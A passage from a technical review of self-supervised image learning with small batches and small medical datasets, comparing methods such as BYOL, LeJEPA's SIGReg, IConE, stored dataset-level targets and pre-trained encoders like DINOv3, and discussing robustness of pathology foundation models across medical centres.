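SimSiam had collapsed on STL-10, where its 10.0% accuracy is no better than chance because the dataset has ten classes. When the batch size fell from 128 to 32, accuracy on STL-10 dropped by 35 points for BYOL and 13 for TriBYOL.

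The learning rate may explain much of this. Li and colleagues report a single rate, 0.03, for all three batch sizes. They used plain gradient descent, for which the usual rule scales the rate in proportion to batch size, so the rate at 32 would have been a quarter of the rate at 128. If 0.03 was too high at 32, BYOL and SimSiam would have become unstable, and a third view could have helped by making each gradient steadier. TriBYOL also keeps batch normalisation, which Grill and colleagues blamed for BYOL's drop in accuracy with small batches, so the experiment doesn't test their explanation.

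A third view also needs 50% more memory, so a fair comparison would set TriBYOL at a batch size of 32 against BYOL at 48. The gain mostly disappears once the encoder is fine-tuned on labels. With encoders pre-trained at a batch size of 128 and fine-tuned on all the STL-10 labels, both methods reached 97.3%.

### Comparing the batch with a fixed shape

*LeJEPA* (2025), by Randall Balestriero and Yann LeCun, uses neither negatives nor a teacher. It matches the views of each image and adds a penalty, SIGReg, that compares the batch's outputs with a Gaussian cloud that is equally wide in every direction. At each step, SIGReg picks several hundred random directions or more, projects all the outputs onto each one, and checks whether the projected values follow a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. For one direction, the penalty is

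B × ∫ |f(t) − exp(−t²/2)|² w(t) dt,

where f(t) is the average of exp(itx) over the B projected values x, exp(−t²/2) is what that average would be for a perfect bell curve, and w(t) is a weight that favours small t.

Because f is a batch average and the formula squares it, chance variation in the batch adds to the penalty. LeJEPA includes a proof that the resulting bias shrinks in proportion to 1/B. The extra term is smallest when all the outputs are identical, so it pulls the encoder towards collapse. The weight in the published code, w(t) = exp(−t²/2), determines its size. Without the leading factor B, the average penalty is 1.06/B for an encoder that fits the bell curve perfectly, and 0.41 at any batch size for a fully collapsed one. With a batch of 16, the perfect encoder's penalty is 0.07, so the penalty still strongly favours it. With a batch of 2, its penalty is 0.53, which is higher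 than the collapsed encoder's.

This fits LeJEPA's statement that the bias caused no concern even at a batch size of 16. However, LeJEPA reports no accuracy figures for batches smaller than 128, and it recommends a batch size of at least 128. A large vision transformer trained on ImageNet for 100 epochs reached 72.2% at a batch size of 128, 74.2% at 256, 74.7% at 512 and 74.1% at 1,024. *T-REGS* (2025), which spreads out the batch's outputs with a different penalty, dropped similarly, from 68.0% at 1,024 to 66.3% at 128. These drops of about two points are small, but SimCLR with DCL lost about as much over the same range.

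*Three Necessary Principles for Self-Supervised Visual Representation Learning* tested what SIGReg adds to a contrastive loss by training a very small vision transformer on STL-10 for 200 epochs, with five random seeds. In every run, the model also learned to predict the representations of hidden patches.

| Batch size | Contrastive loss | Contrastive loss with SIGReg |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 51.6% | 55.0% |
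| 256 | 48.1% | 53.7% |
| 128 | 44.2% | 52.8% |

SIGReg cut the fall from 7.4 points to 2.2. It supplies no extra negatives, so the result suggests that a second way of preventing collapse can make up for weak repulsion from the negatives. The temperature was only 0.07, and a higher one might have recovered part of the same loss without SIGReg. SIGReg did not replace the negatives, since it reached only 49.2% when the experiment matched views without any negatives at a batch size of 512.

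### IConE: an anchor for every image

None of the experiments above used a batch smaller than 32. Almpanakis and Kreshuk tested IConE at every doubling from 1 to 64. It takes the force against collapse out of the batch altogether, by keeping a table with one row for each training image. The row, called an anchor, is a list of 384 or 512 numbers that training adjusts along with the encoder. The loss is the plain sum of three terms:

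- **View term:** the average of 1 − cos(z, z′) over the batch, where z and z′ are two views of one image. It makes the views alike.
- **Anchor term:** the average of 1 − cos(z, eᵢ), where eᵢ is the anchor of image i. It pulls each view and its anchor together.
- **Diversity term:** the average of max(0, cos(eᵢ, eⱼ))² over all pairs of images in the dataset. It pushes apart any two anchors that point in similar directions.

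Only the attraction from the first two loss terms updates the encoder. The repulsion acts between anchors and covers the whole dataset even when the batch holds a single scan. IConE needs no temperature, projection head or teacher.

Almpanakis and Kreshuk checked that each term was necessary on 1,750 artificial points in five overlapping clusters. The k-NN score was 88% with the full loss, and fell to 72% without the view term, 57% without the diversity term and 39% without the anchor term.

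They then compared IConE with older methods on seven sets of 2D medical images, cut to between 500 and 5,000 images, and six sets of 3D scans measuring 64 voxels along each side. The encoder was a ViT-S for the 2D images and a ResNet-18 for the 3D scans. They trained every method for 100 epochs with a learning rate of 0.0001 at every batch size. The table gives balanced accuracy on the 3D sets, measured by a k-NN test with one neighbour.

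| Method | B = 4 | B = 16 | B = 64 | Change from 64 to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VICReg | 50.8% | 55.9% | 59.1% | −8.3 |
| MoCo | 50.8% | 56.7% | 57.2% | −6.4 |
| BYOL | 54.6% | 58.1% | 58.1% | −3.5 |
| SimCLR | 49.9% | 52.0% | 53.1% | −3.2 |
| SwAV | 48.0% | 50.8% | 50.6% | −2.6 |
| DINO | 55.8% | 57.7% | 57.4% | −1.6 |
| IConE | 63.6% | 63.3% | 62.5% | +1.1 |

Four of the six tasks have two classes, one has three and one has eleven, so guessing would score about 40% on average. At a batch size of 4, DINO kept roughly nine-tenths of its advantage over chance. This is a much smaller loss than the claimed 25% at a batch size of 8, although DINO did not perform very well on these scans at any batch size.

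The size of each fall mostly fits the theory. VICReg, which estimates a covariance matrix from each batch, lost the most, and DINO, which averages its centre over past batches, lost the least. SimCLR fell modestly, but it ran at a temperature of 0.5, where q stays fairly large even in small batches.

The performance of MoCo fell because each 3D set has fewer than 2,000 scans, so MoCo's queue of 4,096 included old copies of the anchor's own scan. The queue should otherwise make the batch size irrelevant.

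IConE used the same ResNet-18 as the other methods. That network normally contains batch normalisation, so noisy statistics inside the encoder are unlikely to have caused the falls on their own.

The most useful evidence about the cause comes from a variant of IConE in which Almpanakis and Kreshuk replaced the diversity term with VICReg's variance and covariance penalties, computed over the whole table of anchors instead of the batch. Accuracy stayed within about one or two points of the original IConE at most batch sizes. VICReg's penalties therefore work at small batch sizes when they draw on the whole dataset, which suggests that VICReg's weakness is estimating them from a single batch.

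IConE does not avoid false negatives. Its diversity term pushes apart the anchors of two patients with the same disease as it would any other pair. With 384 numbers per anchor, up to 768 anchors can all be at right angles or farther apart, so in a set of 500 images the term can reach zero with no two anchors similar. The view and anchor terms limit this only to the extent that the encoder has difficulty separating similar scans.

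The default version also needs a lot of memory for large datasets, because it compares all pairs of anchors at every step. With a batch of 4, it uses 2.2 gigabytes for 5,000 images and 637 gigabytes for 100,000. The variant with VICReg's penalties uses 1.0 and 1.7 gigabytes for the same dataset sizes.

The IConE paper tests class imbalance by removing most of the images from half of the classes. IConE kept the highest accuracy at every degree of imbalance, with an especially clear lead on the rare classes, though the paper gives these results only as curves. It explains the lead by noting that a rare image's anchor continues to push against the others even when the image is missing from the batch, which is plausible. However, the test used a batch size of 64 to limit collapse in the older methods, so it doesn't show how IConE handles rare classes in tiny batches, a combination a clinic may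 face.

### Measuring the gradient error

In their October 2026 paper on dataset-level regularisation, Almpanakis and Kreshuk measured how far a small batch pushes representations in the wrong direction. They used a variant of SIGReg that turns the bell curve into a target for each image. For every random direction, it sorts the images by their projected value and gives the image at position k (counting from 0) the target

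Φ⁻¹( (k + ½) / n ),

where n is the number of images sorted and Φ⁻¹ gives the value below which a chosen fraction of a bell curve lies. The penalty is the squared distance between each image's projected value and its target.

They used cosine similarity to compare the reference gradient, from sorting the whole dataset, with the small-batch estimate, from sorting only a batch. A similarity of 1 means the two point in the same direction, 0 means their directions are unrelated, and −1 means they are opposite. They made this comparison at three points in training, with three seeds, on their natural, 2D biomedical and 3D datasets. They also tested whole-dataset targets that were 128 updates old.

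| Source of the gradient | Start of training | Epoch 50 | Epoch 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch of 1 | −0.05 | −0.42 | −0.36 |
| Batch of 64 | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| Whole dataset, 128 updates ago | 0.45 | 0.72 | 0.91 |

The negative values follow from the formula. A single image takes the middle position, so its target is Φ⁻¹(½) = 0 in every direction, and the penalty pulls every image towards the same point. With two images, the targets are −0.67 and 0.67, so the penalty never pushes an image farther than 0.67 from zero. Random noise alone would blur the correct direction but would not reverse it on average.

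This is direct evidence of the error that theory predicts for small batches, but only for one kind of penalty, and it does not measure SimCLR's bias or DINO's noisy centre. The gradient is also taken with respect to the representations, not the encoder's weights, and nobody has worked out how many points of accuracy are lost at a given cosine similarity.

### Targets from the whole dataset

The same paper replaces the batch's estimate with stored targets. Every half epoch, the program encodes the whole dataset, computes a target for each image and saves the targets in main memory. Until the next refresh, each training step pulls the images in the batch towards their targets. A contrastive version spreads its targets over a sphere and keeps each one near its image's current representation. Training took about 10% longer for the SIGReg version and 4% longer for the contrastive one, with essentially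 no extra GPU memory.

The table gives balanced accuracy from a linear probe, averaged over small batch sizes (2 to 64 for medical images and mostly 2 to 32 for photographs).

| Images | SIGReg variant, batch only | With stored targets | SimCLR | Contrastive, with stored targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 45.6% | 58.4% | 59.4% | 59.5% |
| 2D biomedical | 67.4% | 72.8% | 63.6% | 70.1% |
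| 3D biomedical | 55.9% | 64.0% | 57.5% | 61.8% |

The SIGReg variant gained 5 to 13 points. SimCLR gained 4 to 7 points on biomedical images but almost nothing on photographs, though it gained 2.3 points on photographs in a k-NN test. The SIGReg baseline uses sorted targets within each batch instead of LeJEPA's own statistic, so LeJEPA might do better than the results in that column.

Training length also affects the two losses differently. On three datasets, the SIGReg version's lead under a linear probe grew from 10.8 points at epoch 100 to 11.6 at epoch 200, while the contrastive version's lead shrank from 1.7 to 0.5. Part of SimCLR's disadvantage in small batches is therefore slow learning, which more epochs can fix, as Chen, Kornblith and colleagues found with larger batches. More epochs don't correct a SIGReg batch estimate that points in the wrong direction.

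Stored targets go stale as the encoder changes. In the gradient test, lowering the learning rate to a hundredth of its usual value raised the agreement of 128-update-old targets from 0.45 to 0.69 at the start of training, so staleness depends on how much the encoder has learned since the refresh. For N images and a batch size of B, half an epoch is N/(2B) updates. That is about 35 updates with 138 images and a batch of 2, and 1,250 with 5,000 images and the same batch size, which is roughly ten times the greatest age that Almpanakis and Kreshuk measured. The method still worked at such settings, and refreshing more often than every half epoch did not improve results, so staleness was apparently not the main limit.

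Class imbalance is a harder problem. When Almpanakis and Kreshuk made some classes rare, stored targets raised a linear probe's average recall on those classes by 8.6 points for SIGReg and 10.3 for SimCLR. But a target from the whole dataset reflects its class proportions, so if 20 of 200 patients are sick, the healthy patients occupy nine-tenths of the positions on the bell curve. In the gradient test, the rarer a class became, the farther the full-dataset gradient for its images moved from the one that equal class sizes would give. Rebalancing the targets brings the two gradients back together, but it requires labels, which self-supervised pre-training is supposed to do without.

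### Who ran the baselines

The results for SogCLR, TriBYOL, IConE and the stored targets all come from the teams that invented those methods, and the comparisons that favour CASS come from its inventors. Li and colleagues used short runs to search for a learning rate, momentum and weight decay. Almpanakis and Kreshuk gave every method in the IConE study the same optimiser settings and left the older methods' own settings at their defaults.

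The October paper uses IConE as a baseline, and shows how much a method's role in a comparison can matter. Almpanakis and Kreshuk report scores for ten 2D medical datasets at batch sizes from 2 to 64. The linear-probe results below are their scores averaged over the ten datasets.

| Method | 500 images | 5,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| DINO | 55.0% | 57.1% |
| SimCLR | 56.0% | 68.9% |
| BYOL | 56.9% | 65.0% |
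| IConE | 61.6% | 68.4% |
| VICReg | 61.9% | 69.0% |
| Contrastive, with stored targets | 63.1% | 80.2% |
| SIGReg variant, with stored targets | 66.2% | 79.7% |

IConE outperformed the older methods in its own paper, but here it only tied with VICReg. It was still the best method on two sets of abdominal CT images with 500 examples, where it beat BYOL by 18 and 21 points, but it did worse than BYOL on skin lesions and colon tissue. The average covers batch sizes up to 64, so it does not show IConE's advantage at the smallest ones.

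DINO's row in the table looks wrong because ten times as many images, and therefore ten times as many updates, raised its score by only 2 points, while every other method gained at least 6. DINO's default settings come from runs on over a million photographs, and nobody adjusted them for small datasets, so a clinic shouldn't conclude from this result that DINO can't learn from small datasets.

Two of the remedies, DCL and SIGReg, have been tested independently, both with favourable results. Chattopadhyay and colleagues found that DCL beat SimCLR on all three of their small medical datasets. Researchers outside the LeJEPA team tested adding SIGReg to a contrastive loss, but their experiment stopped at a batch size of 128.

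## Starting from a model pre-trained elsewhere

A clinic with a few hundred scans can skip pre-training by downloading an encoder already trained on millions of images. In most experiments this works better than pre-training from random weights on a small dataset, and it avoids much of the difficulty with small batches. Further self-supervised training on the clinic's own scans can raise scores by a few points. Downloaded encoders do worst on some specialised images, such as PET scans and tissue slides.

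### Three ways to use a borrowed encoder

The way to use a pre-trained encoder with the least computation is to freeze it, run every scan through it once, store the representations and train a small classifier on them. Batch size then hardly matters, because the frozen encoder can process one scan at a time and the classifier is trained only on the stored representations. A ViT-B vision transformer produces 768 numbers per image, so a batch of 1,024 representations takes up about 3 megabytes. A linear classifier for a yes-or-no question has 769 weights to learn, compared with about 86 million in the encoder.

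The second way is fine-tuning on the clinic's labels, which changes the encoder too. This is ordinary supervised training, so a small batch makes the gradient noisier but doesn't bias it. Phuntsho and colleagues also describe parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which trains only a small share of the weights, often newly added ones.

The third way is to continue self-supervised pre-training on local unlabelled scans before training a classifier. This brings back the questions about batch and dataset size, though the encoder now starts with useful features. An early example is REMEDIS, which Azizi, Culp and colleagues introduced in 2022 and tested on skin photographs, retina photographs, pathology slides, chest X-rays and mammograms. They used a single contrastive method, so it remained unclear whether other methods would do as well.

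### Eight methods on eleven datasets

Bundele, Sarıtaş and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Self-Supervised Learning in Medical Imaging*, compared eight methods on eleven public medical datasets with 546 to 165,466 training images each. The methods were SimCLR, BYOL, DINO, VICReg, Barlow Twins, MoCo v3 (which drops MoCo's queue), NNCLR (which also treats an image's nearest neighbour as a positive) and ReSSL (which trains two views to agree on which other images they resemble).

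They pre-trained a ResNet-50 and a ViT-S with each method on 64 × 64 pixel images at a batch size of 256, then trained a linear classifier on the frozen encoder. For every method and dataset, they tried 12 combinations of learning rate and weight decay and kept the one that did best on labelled validation images. The study therefore covers small datasets with careful tuning, but not small batches.

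Self-supervision beat supervised training on 7 of the 11 datasets when the networks started from random weights. That count compares the best of eight self-supervised methods with a single supervised network, and the lead was less than half a percentage point on four of the seven datasets. MoCo v3, the strongest single method from random weights, beat supervised training on only four datasets.

The table gives ResNet-50 accuracies on six of the datasets. They come from a longer version of the paper that Bundele, Sarıtaş and colleagues (2024) released under the same title.

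| Dataset (training images) | Supervised, random start | Best self-supervised, random start | Supervised, ImageNet start | Best self-supervised, ImageNet start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast ultrasound (546) | 83.7% | 85.3% | 85.6% | 89.0% |
| Retina photographs (1,080) | 52.1% | 52.5% | 51.6% | 54.1% |
| Chest X-rays (4,708) | 84.3% | 91.0% | 89.4% | 95.4% |
| Skin lesions (7,007) | 74.7% | 74.8% | 82.8% | 79.3% |
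| Colon tissue (89,996) | 91.5% | 93.4% | 94.1% | 94.1% |
| Kidney cells (165,466) | 70.0% | 59.7% | 71.7% | 60.6% |

The supervised network with ImageNet weights, the baseline a clinic would most likely use, beat every self-supervised method on 7 of the 11 datasets, sometimes by tiny margins. Self-supervision kept a real lead only on the three smallest datasets. All eight self-supervised methods beat the supervised network on chest X-rays, six did on breast ultrasound, and only BYOL did on retina photographs. The breast test set has 156 images, so the 3.3-point gap there is about five images.

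The larger datasets favour the supervised network partly because the self-supervised encoders stayed frozen in the test.

### How much the ImageNet weights added

Starting self-supervised pre-training from ImageNet weights instead of random ones raised the ResNet-50's accuracy in 75 of 88 combinations of method and dataset. Averaged over the eleven datasets, DINO gained 8.2 points and BYOL 6.5, while the other six methods gained between 2.1 and 5.3. Both DINO and BYOL had been among the weakest methods when pre-training started from random weights.

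The most extreme case was the ViT-S on the 546 breast images. From random weights, both DINO and BYOL ended with an AUC of exactly 0.5 and an accuracy of 73.1%, which is what a classifier scores by always giving the more common answer. From ImageNet weights, their AUCs were 0.91 and 0.88. A batch of 256 is nearly half of this dataset, so the 400 epochs of pre-training that Bundele and colleagues report come to at most 1,200 updates. They also mention adjusting the length to the size of the dataset, so the real number may differ. The failure is consistent with too little training, and it shows that DINO can learn nothing useful from a few hundred images when it starts from random weights.

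ImageNet weights from supervised and self-supervised training showed no clear difference in performance. The supervised weights did better in 24 of 44 comparisons and the self-supervised ones in 20.

The benefit of starting from weights pre-trained elsewhere is clearer when the number of labels varies. The next table gives the ResNet-50's accuracy, averaged over all eleven datasets, with the classifier trained on 1%, 10% or all of the labels. Pre-training used all the images in every case.

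| Method | Start | 1% of labels | 10% | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO | Random | 66.9% | 71.6% | 74.0% |
| DINO | ImageNet | 76.8% | 80.8% | 82.2% |
| BYOL | Random | 71.0% | 74.9% | 76.4% |
| BYOL | ImageNet | 76.0% | 80.0% | 82.9% |
| MoCo v3 | Random | 73.3% | 78.5% | 80.0% |
| MoCo v3 | ImageNet | 76.0% | 79.9% | 82.2% |

DINO performed better when it started from ImageNet weights and used 1% of the labels than when it started from random weights and used all the labels. For MoCo v3, starting from ImageNet weights helped about as much as having ten times as many labels.

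These averages cover datasets of very different sizes. DINO with ImageNet weights scored 93.8% using one per cent of the chest X-rays (47 images), the same as with all 4,708. With one per cent of the breast images (about five), the same encoder scored 74.4%, barely better than always giving the more common answer. Tuning also used all the validation labels (78 for the breast images), so a clinic with only five labels could not repeat the procedure.

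The ResNet-50 beat the ViT-S on 8 of 11 datasets when starting from random weights and on 9 of 11 when starting from ImageNet weights. It also generally lost less accuracy when labels were scarce.

### Moving between datasets and spotting unfamiliar images

Bundele and colleagues also pre-trained an encoder on one dataset and trained the linear classifier on each of the other ten. With random starting weights, pre-training a ResNet-50 on colon tissue instead of the target dataset reduced accuracy by 3% to 10%, depending on the method. Pre-training it on the 546 breast images reduced accuracy by 13% with SimCLR, 23% with MoCo v3 and 43% with ReSSL. An encoder pre-trained on a few hundred images of one kind therefore transfers poorly to other kinds of medical images.

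Starting from ImageNet weights improved this kind of transfer on every target dataset, by between 2% and 13% on average. With those weights, the ViT-S, which had trailed the ResNet-50 on its own datasets, beat it on 8 of 11 target datasets.

Pooling datasets for pre-training helped only when the datasets were similar. Three of the eleven datasets contain the same kind of abdominal CT scans, sliced in different directions. Pre-training on all three together, starting from random weights, worked about as well as pre-training on one of them starting from ImageNet weights. Pooling CT slices with colon tissue images and chest X-rays did not consistently improve accuracy.

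A deployed model should also detect images it was not meant to handle. Bundele and colleagues measured how far a new image's representation lies from the nearest class average in the training data, scaled by how widely the training representations spread in each direction. A large distance marks the image as unfamiliar. They pre-trained on each dataset in turn and tested whether the distance could identify images from the other ten.

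With random starting weights, the ResNet-50's average AUC for detecting unfamiliar images ranged from 0.85 with BYOL to 0.93 with NNCLR, and the ViT-S did better with every method. Starting from ImageNet weights tended to improve detection on the smaller datasets, but the ResNet-50 did better from random weights with SimCLR, ReSSL, MoCo v3 and VICReg. Pooling different kinds of image improved detection, though it had not improved accuracy. This test is easy, since the encoder has to distinguish images as different as a breast ultrasound and a blood cell. A chest X-ray from a new machine, or one showing a disease missing from the training data, would be much harder to flag.

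### Chest X-rays from three starting points

ImageNet is small by current standards. DINOv2, a successor to DINO, learned from 142 million unlabelled images, and Tayebi Arasteh, Misera and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing diagnostic deep learning via self-supervised pretraining*, tested it as a starting point for reading chest X-rays. They used 805,805 X-rays from six collections and fine-tuned a ViT-B on each, in batches of 32, from three sets of weights:

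- DINOv2;
- supervised training on ImageNet-21K, about 14 million labelled photographs;
- supervised training on 210,625 labelled X-rays from MIMIC, the Boston archive.

The table gives the AUC averaged over findings. DINOv2 has two scores because the comparison with MIMIC covers only the findings labelled in both collections.

| Collection | Fine-tuning images | DINOv2 | ImageNet-21K | DINOv2, shared findings | MIMIC X-rays, shared findings |
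|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hanoi | 15,000 | 0.889 | 0.864 | 0.916 | 0.945 |
| NIH | 86,524 | 0.798 | 0.791 | 0.780 | 0.787 |
| Alicante, Spain | 88,480 | 0.876 | 0.871 | 0.879 | 0.893 |
| Stanford | 128,356 | 0.800 | 0.796 | 0.800 | 0.795 |
| Aachen, Germany | 153,537 | 0.897 | 0.895 | 0.885 | 0.883 |
| Boston (MIMIC) | 170,153 | 0.805 | 0.799 | – | – |

DINOv2 beat the ImageNet weights on all six collections. Its lead was 0.025 with 15,000 fine-tuning images and at most 0.007 with more, so the choice of pre-trained weights matters less as the clinic's own labelled data grow. The comparison does not isolate the effect of self-supervision, because DINOv2 was also pre-trained on ten times as many images and split each X-ray into smaller patches.

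The X-ray weights beat DINOv2 on the three smaller collections, again by the most in Hanoi, and lost narrowly on the two larger ones. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues nevertheless recommend DINOv2 when there are few training images, which their figures don't support. Krones's small transformer also gained most in Hanoi from pre-training on chest X-rays. The MIMIC network had an unusual advantage because it had already trained on labels for the same findings it would later diagnose. A clinic will seldom find a public model trained on its exact question. Even the smallest of these collections has 15,000 labelled images, far more than most clinics have for a less common condition.

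### General models against medical ones

DINOv3, the next model in the series, was trained on 1.7 billion images, and its largest version has seven billion weights. In *Does DINOv3 Set a New Medical Vision Standard?*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) froze three of the smaller DINOv3 versions and tested them on X-rays, ultrasound, endoscopy, CT, MRI, PET, pathology slides and electron microscopy. For three-dimensional scans, they ran the encoder on each slice and averaged the results.

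On several tasks, DINOv3 outperformed BiomedCLIP, which was trained on medical images and captions from research articles, and CT-Net, a model built for CT. It did badly on whole pathology slides, electron microscopy and PET, where researchers concluded that its features lack the necessary specialisation. Larger versions and higher resolution did not reliably improve results. A clinic with one modest GPU therefore loses little by trying the smallest version first.

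General and specialised weights also tied in a much smaller experiment. *Using Deep Learning Models Pretrained by Self-Supervised Learning for Protein Localization* (Isselmann, Göksu and colleagues, 2026) uses 6,301 fluorescence microscope images of human cells to predict where in the cell a protein sits. It compares DINO encoders trained only on these images, on ImageNet, or on about 120,000 images from a larger microscopy collection. Training on the 6,301 images ran for 200 epochs with a batch size of 48. The scores are F1, averaged over 17 locations in the cell.

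| Encoder | ViT-S | ViT-B |
|---|---|---|
| Own images only, from random weights | 0.686 | 0.631 |
| ImageNet, frozen | 0.665 | 0.688 |
| ImageNet, then DINO on own images | 0.701 | 0.695 |
| Microscopy collection, frozen | – | 0.682 |
| Microscopy collection, then DINO on own images | – | 0.705 |

The best scores in these rows lie within 0.02 of one another, and each score varied by 0.02 to 0.03 between test folds, so the differences are too small to rank the three pre-training histories. The table shows that DINO can learn useful features from about 5,700 images at a batch size of 48 if it runs for long enough (about 24,000 updates) and the network is small. The ViT-B, which has four times as many weights, did clearly worse when it started from random weights.

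Isselmann and colleagues pre-trained encoders on 90% of the local images and then cross-validated the classifier on the whole dataset. These encoders had therefore already trained on most of the test images, though without the labels, which makes their results look better relative to those of a frozen ImageNet encoder.

Some groups have trained large medical models directly on three-dimensional scans. Yamamoto and Kikuchi (2026) pre-trained *TotalFM* on about 287,000 CT series with masked reconstruction, then trained it to match scans to sentences from radiology reports. Cropping to one organ at a time let them fit 32 crops on a GPU. The models they compare it with take in larger volumes and fit between 1 (RadFM) and 18 (Merlin) per GPU.

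TotalFM can look for a disease without labelled examples, by checking whether an organ's representation is closer to a sentence that reports the disease or to one that rules it out. On scans from an outside hospital, it had a higher F1 than CT-CLIP, an earlier model of this type, for 5 of 6 organs, and a higher F1 than Merlin for 9 of 14. A hospital with no labels could start from a model like this. The comparison is only between large models, so it doesn't show whether any of them beats a small classifier trained on a few dozen local cases.

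Models pre-trained elsewhere transfer less well to outlining organs and tumours. Phuntsho and colleagues report that SAM, a general model that outlines whatever object a user points to, does poorly on the pancreas and the spine without further training. It improved considerably after fine-tuning on medical images outlined by experts, but a small clinic lacks such images.

### Continuing on a thousand images

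DINOv3 is hard to train further in the way it was first trained, because its published weights do not include the teacher network or the state of the optimiser. Rodas, Montesino and colleagues (2025), in *DIET-CP*, get round this with a much simpler loss that needs only the encoder. They treat every unlabelled image as a class of its own and train the network to say which image it is looking at:

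loss = −log [ exp(wₙ·f) / Σₖ exp(wₖ·f) ],

where f is the representation of an altered copy of image n, wₖ is a trainable list of numbers for image k, and the sum runs over all the images in the dataset. As in IConE, a table with one row per image replaces the negatives, so every step compares a scan with the whole dataset whatever the batch size.

They trained on up to 1,000 images at a batch size of 32. For the first 5% of the 150 epochs, they trained only the table. They then also trained the encoder's last two transformer blocks and left the earlier ones frozen. They also softened the targets, giving about 70% of the target probability to the correct image and spreading the rest evenly over all the images. A run took less than ten minutes on a fast data-centre card.

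The table gives F1 scores in per cent before and after this training, averaged over nine small medical datasets. All three encoders are ViT-B.

| Encoder | k-NN before | k-NN after | Linear probe before | Linear probe after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 53.1 | 70.8 | 71.5 | 76.3 |
| DINOv3 | 60.4 | 72.8 | 74.8 | 79.2 |
| MAE | 48.1 | 62.0 | 60.6 | 69.0 |

The k-NN gains are surprising, because the loss treats two patients with the same disease as different classes. The frozen early blocks and the softened targets probably limit how far the network can push similar scans apart, though Rodas and colleagues did not test this explanation. In their tests with a small DINOv2 encoder, about 1,000 images were enough for a clear gain on the linear probe, and adding more did not help further.

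The training can also make the encoder worse. DINOv3's linear-probe score fell by 4.3 points on retina photographs graded for diabetic eye disease. It fell by 12.4 points on photographs of aircraft and 8.6 on photographs of food, which resemble the images DINOv3 had already learned from. The method seems to help when the new images differ from the old ones and to degrade good features when they don't. Rodas and colleagues know of no way to predict which will happen without labels, so a clinic would need a labelled sample to check whether its encoder had improved.

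That check is hard to do well with little data. The scores come from the datasets' validation images, and there are only 78 of these for breast ultrasound and 120 for the retina. DINOv3's gain of 9.9 points on breast ultrasound therefore depends on a handful of images. The average over nine datasets is more reliable than the result for any single dataset. The study also compared each encoder only with its earlier version, and did not test whether fine-tuning on the same 1,000 labels would have gained as much or more.

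Isselmann and colleagues saw a smaller improvement from continuing DINO training, 0.036 for the ViT-S and 0.007 for the ViT-B, and sometimes a loss. Their images have two colour channels, one for the protein and one for the cell nucleus, while an ImageNet encoder takes three. Putting the two channels in two of the encoder's three input channels and leaving the third blank worked best. Running the encoder on each channel separately and joining the results lowered the score after continued training, from 0.653 to 0.633 for the ViT-S. A hospital that combines several MRI sequences of the same patient would face the same choice.

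For three-dimensional scans, *nnFoundation* (2026) used DINOv2's method with 4 to 6 scans per GPU. The pre-trained model did better than training from scratch, and extending the run from 100 to 400 epochs brought a further strong improvement. A long run at a small batch size may therefore be worthwhile if the clinic has enough scans for it.

### What can rule a borrowed model out

Some types of image have no suitable pre-trained model. Liu and colleagues found DINOv3 weak on PET scans, and a clinic may not find a large encoder trained on its particular tracer or staining method. The clinic can then continue pre-training on local scans, but the breast ultrasound result suggests still starting from general weights.

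Licences can also restrict the use of a pre-trained model. Five of the six X-ray collections that Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues used are public for research, which does not by itself permit a hospital to build a diagnostic product on them. The terms for a model's weights may also differ from the terms for its training data, so the hospital needs to check both before it invests in labelling.

A harder problem is that people outside the developer may not know what data a large model was trained on. If that data included public test images, the model's scores on them will be inflated. *Evaluating General Purpose Vision Foundation Models for Medical Image Analysis*, a 2023 study of DINOv2 on radiology images, argues that such an overlap is unlikely because Meta chose most of DINOv2's 142 million training images for their similarity to existing photograph collections. The study inferred this from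 how the images were collected and did not search them. The risk of overlap is more obvious for BiomedCLIP, which was trained on figures from research articles, because these often reprint examples from public medical datasets.

Yamamoto and Kikuchi avoided the problem by keeping every training patient out of the validation set and testing on a hospital that supplied no training data. A clinic can similarly test any downloaded model on scans it took after the model's release.

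## Reliability in clinical use

A clinic needs to know more about a model than its average accuracy. A model can score well overall and still fail on scans from a new machine, miss disease more often in women than in men, or give probabilities that are too high at one hospital and too low at another. Researchers have found all of these faults in models built on large pre-trained encoders, but none varied only the amount of pre-training data, so the link between pre-training on few scans and unreliability in the clinic is an inference.

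### Encoders that recognise the hospital

Most of the evidence comes from digital pathology, in which a scanner photographs stained tissue on a glass slide. Laboratories cut and stain tissue differently, and scanners differ in colour and sharpness. Two crops of one slide share all these traits, so an encoder can match them partly by recognising the laboratory. The colour changes usually applied to crops during training make this harder but evidently don't prevent it.

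De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, tested ten large pathology encoders and one small one on 2,000 patches of tissue from five cancer types and five medical centres. For each patch they found the 50 patches with the most similar representations and calculated a robustness index:

R = (neighbours with the same cancer type) / (neighbours from the same centre).

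An index below 1 means that similarity depends more on the centre than on the cancer. They also trained a simple classifier on the frozen representations to predict either the cancer type or the centre. Always giving the most common answer would score 25% on either task. The table shows seven of the encoders. The sizes of the large training sets come from *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (Ebbert and Della Corte, 2025).

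| Encoder | Pre-training data | Cancer type | Centre | Robustness index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SRA MoCo v3 | Small set, one tissue type | 48.6% | 69.2% | – |
| Phikon | 40 million patches | 82.9% | 98.7% | 0.84 |
| Phikon-v2 | 460 million patches | 83.0% | 99.3% | 0.74 |
| UNI | 100,000 slides | 71.3% | 95.6% | 0.88 |
| UNI2-h | Over 350,000 slides | 75.4% | 96.0% | 0.93 |
| Virchow | 1.5 million slides | 72.7% | 93.2% | 0.93 |
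| Virchow2 | 3.1 million slides | 78.6% | 95.7% | 1.20 |

The classifier identified the centre more accurately than the cancer type with every encoder. This may partly come from recognising individual slides, because de Jong and colleagues took ten patches from each slide and do not mention keeping them together in cross-validation. The centre also contributed to wrong diagnoses. When a nearest-neighbour vote with Phikon-v2 gave the wrong cancer type, more than 95% of the closest neighbours that caused the error came from the same centre as the misread patch, compared with 20% expected by chance.

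SRA MoCo v3 is the only encoder in the table that was pre-trained on a small dataset. The centre was hardest to identify from its output, but it was also the worst at recognising the cancer, and it was designed for robustness. Its results therefore give no evidence that pre-training on little data strengthens the hospital's signature.

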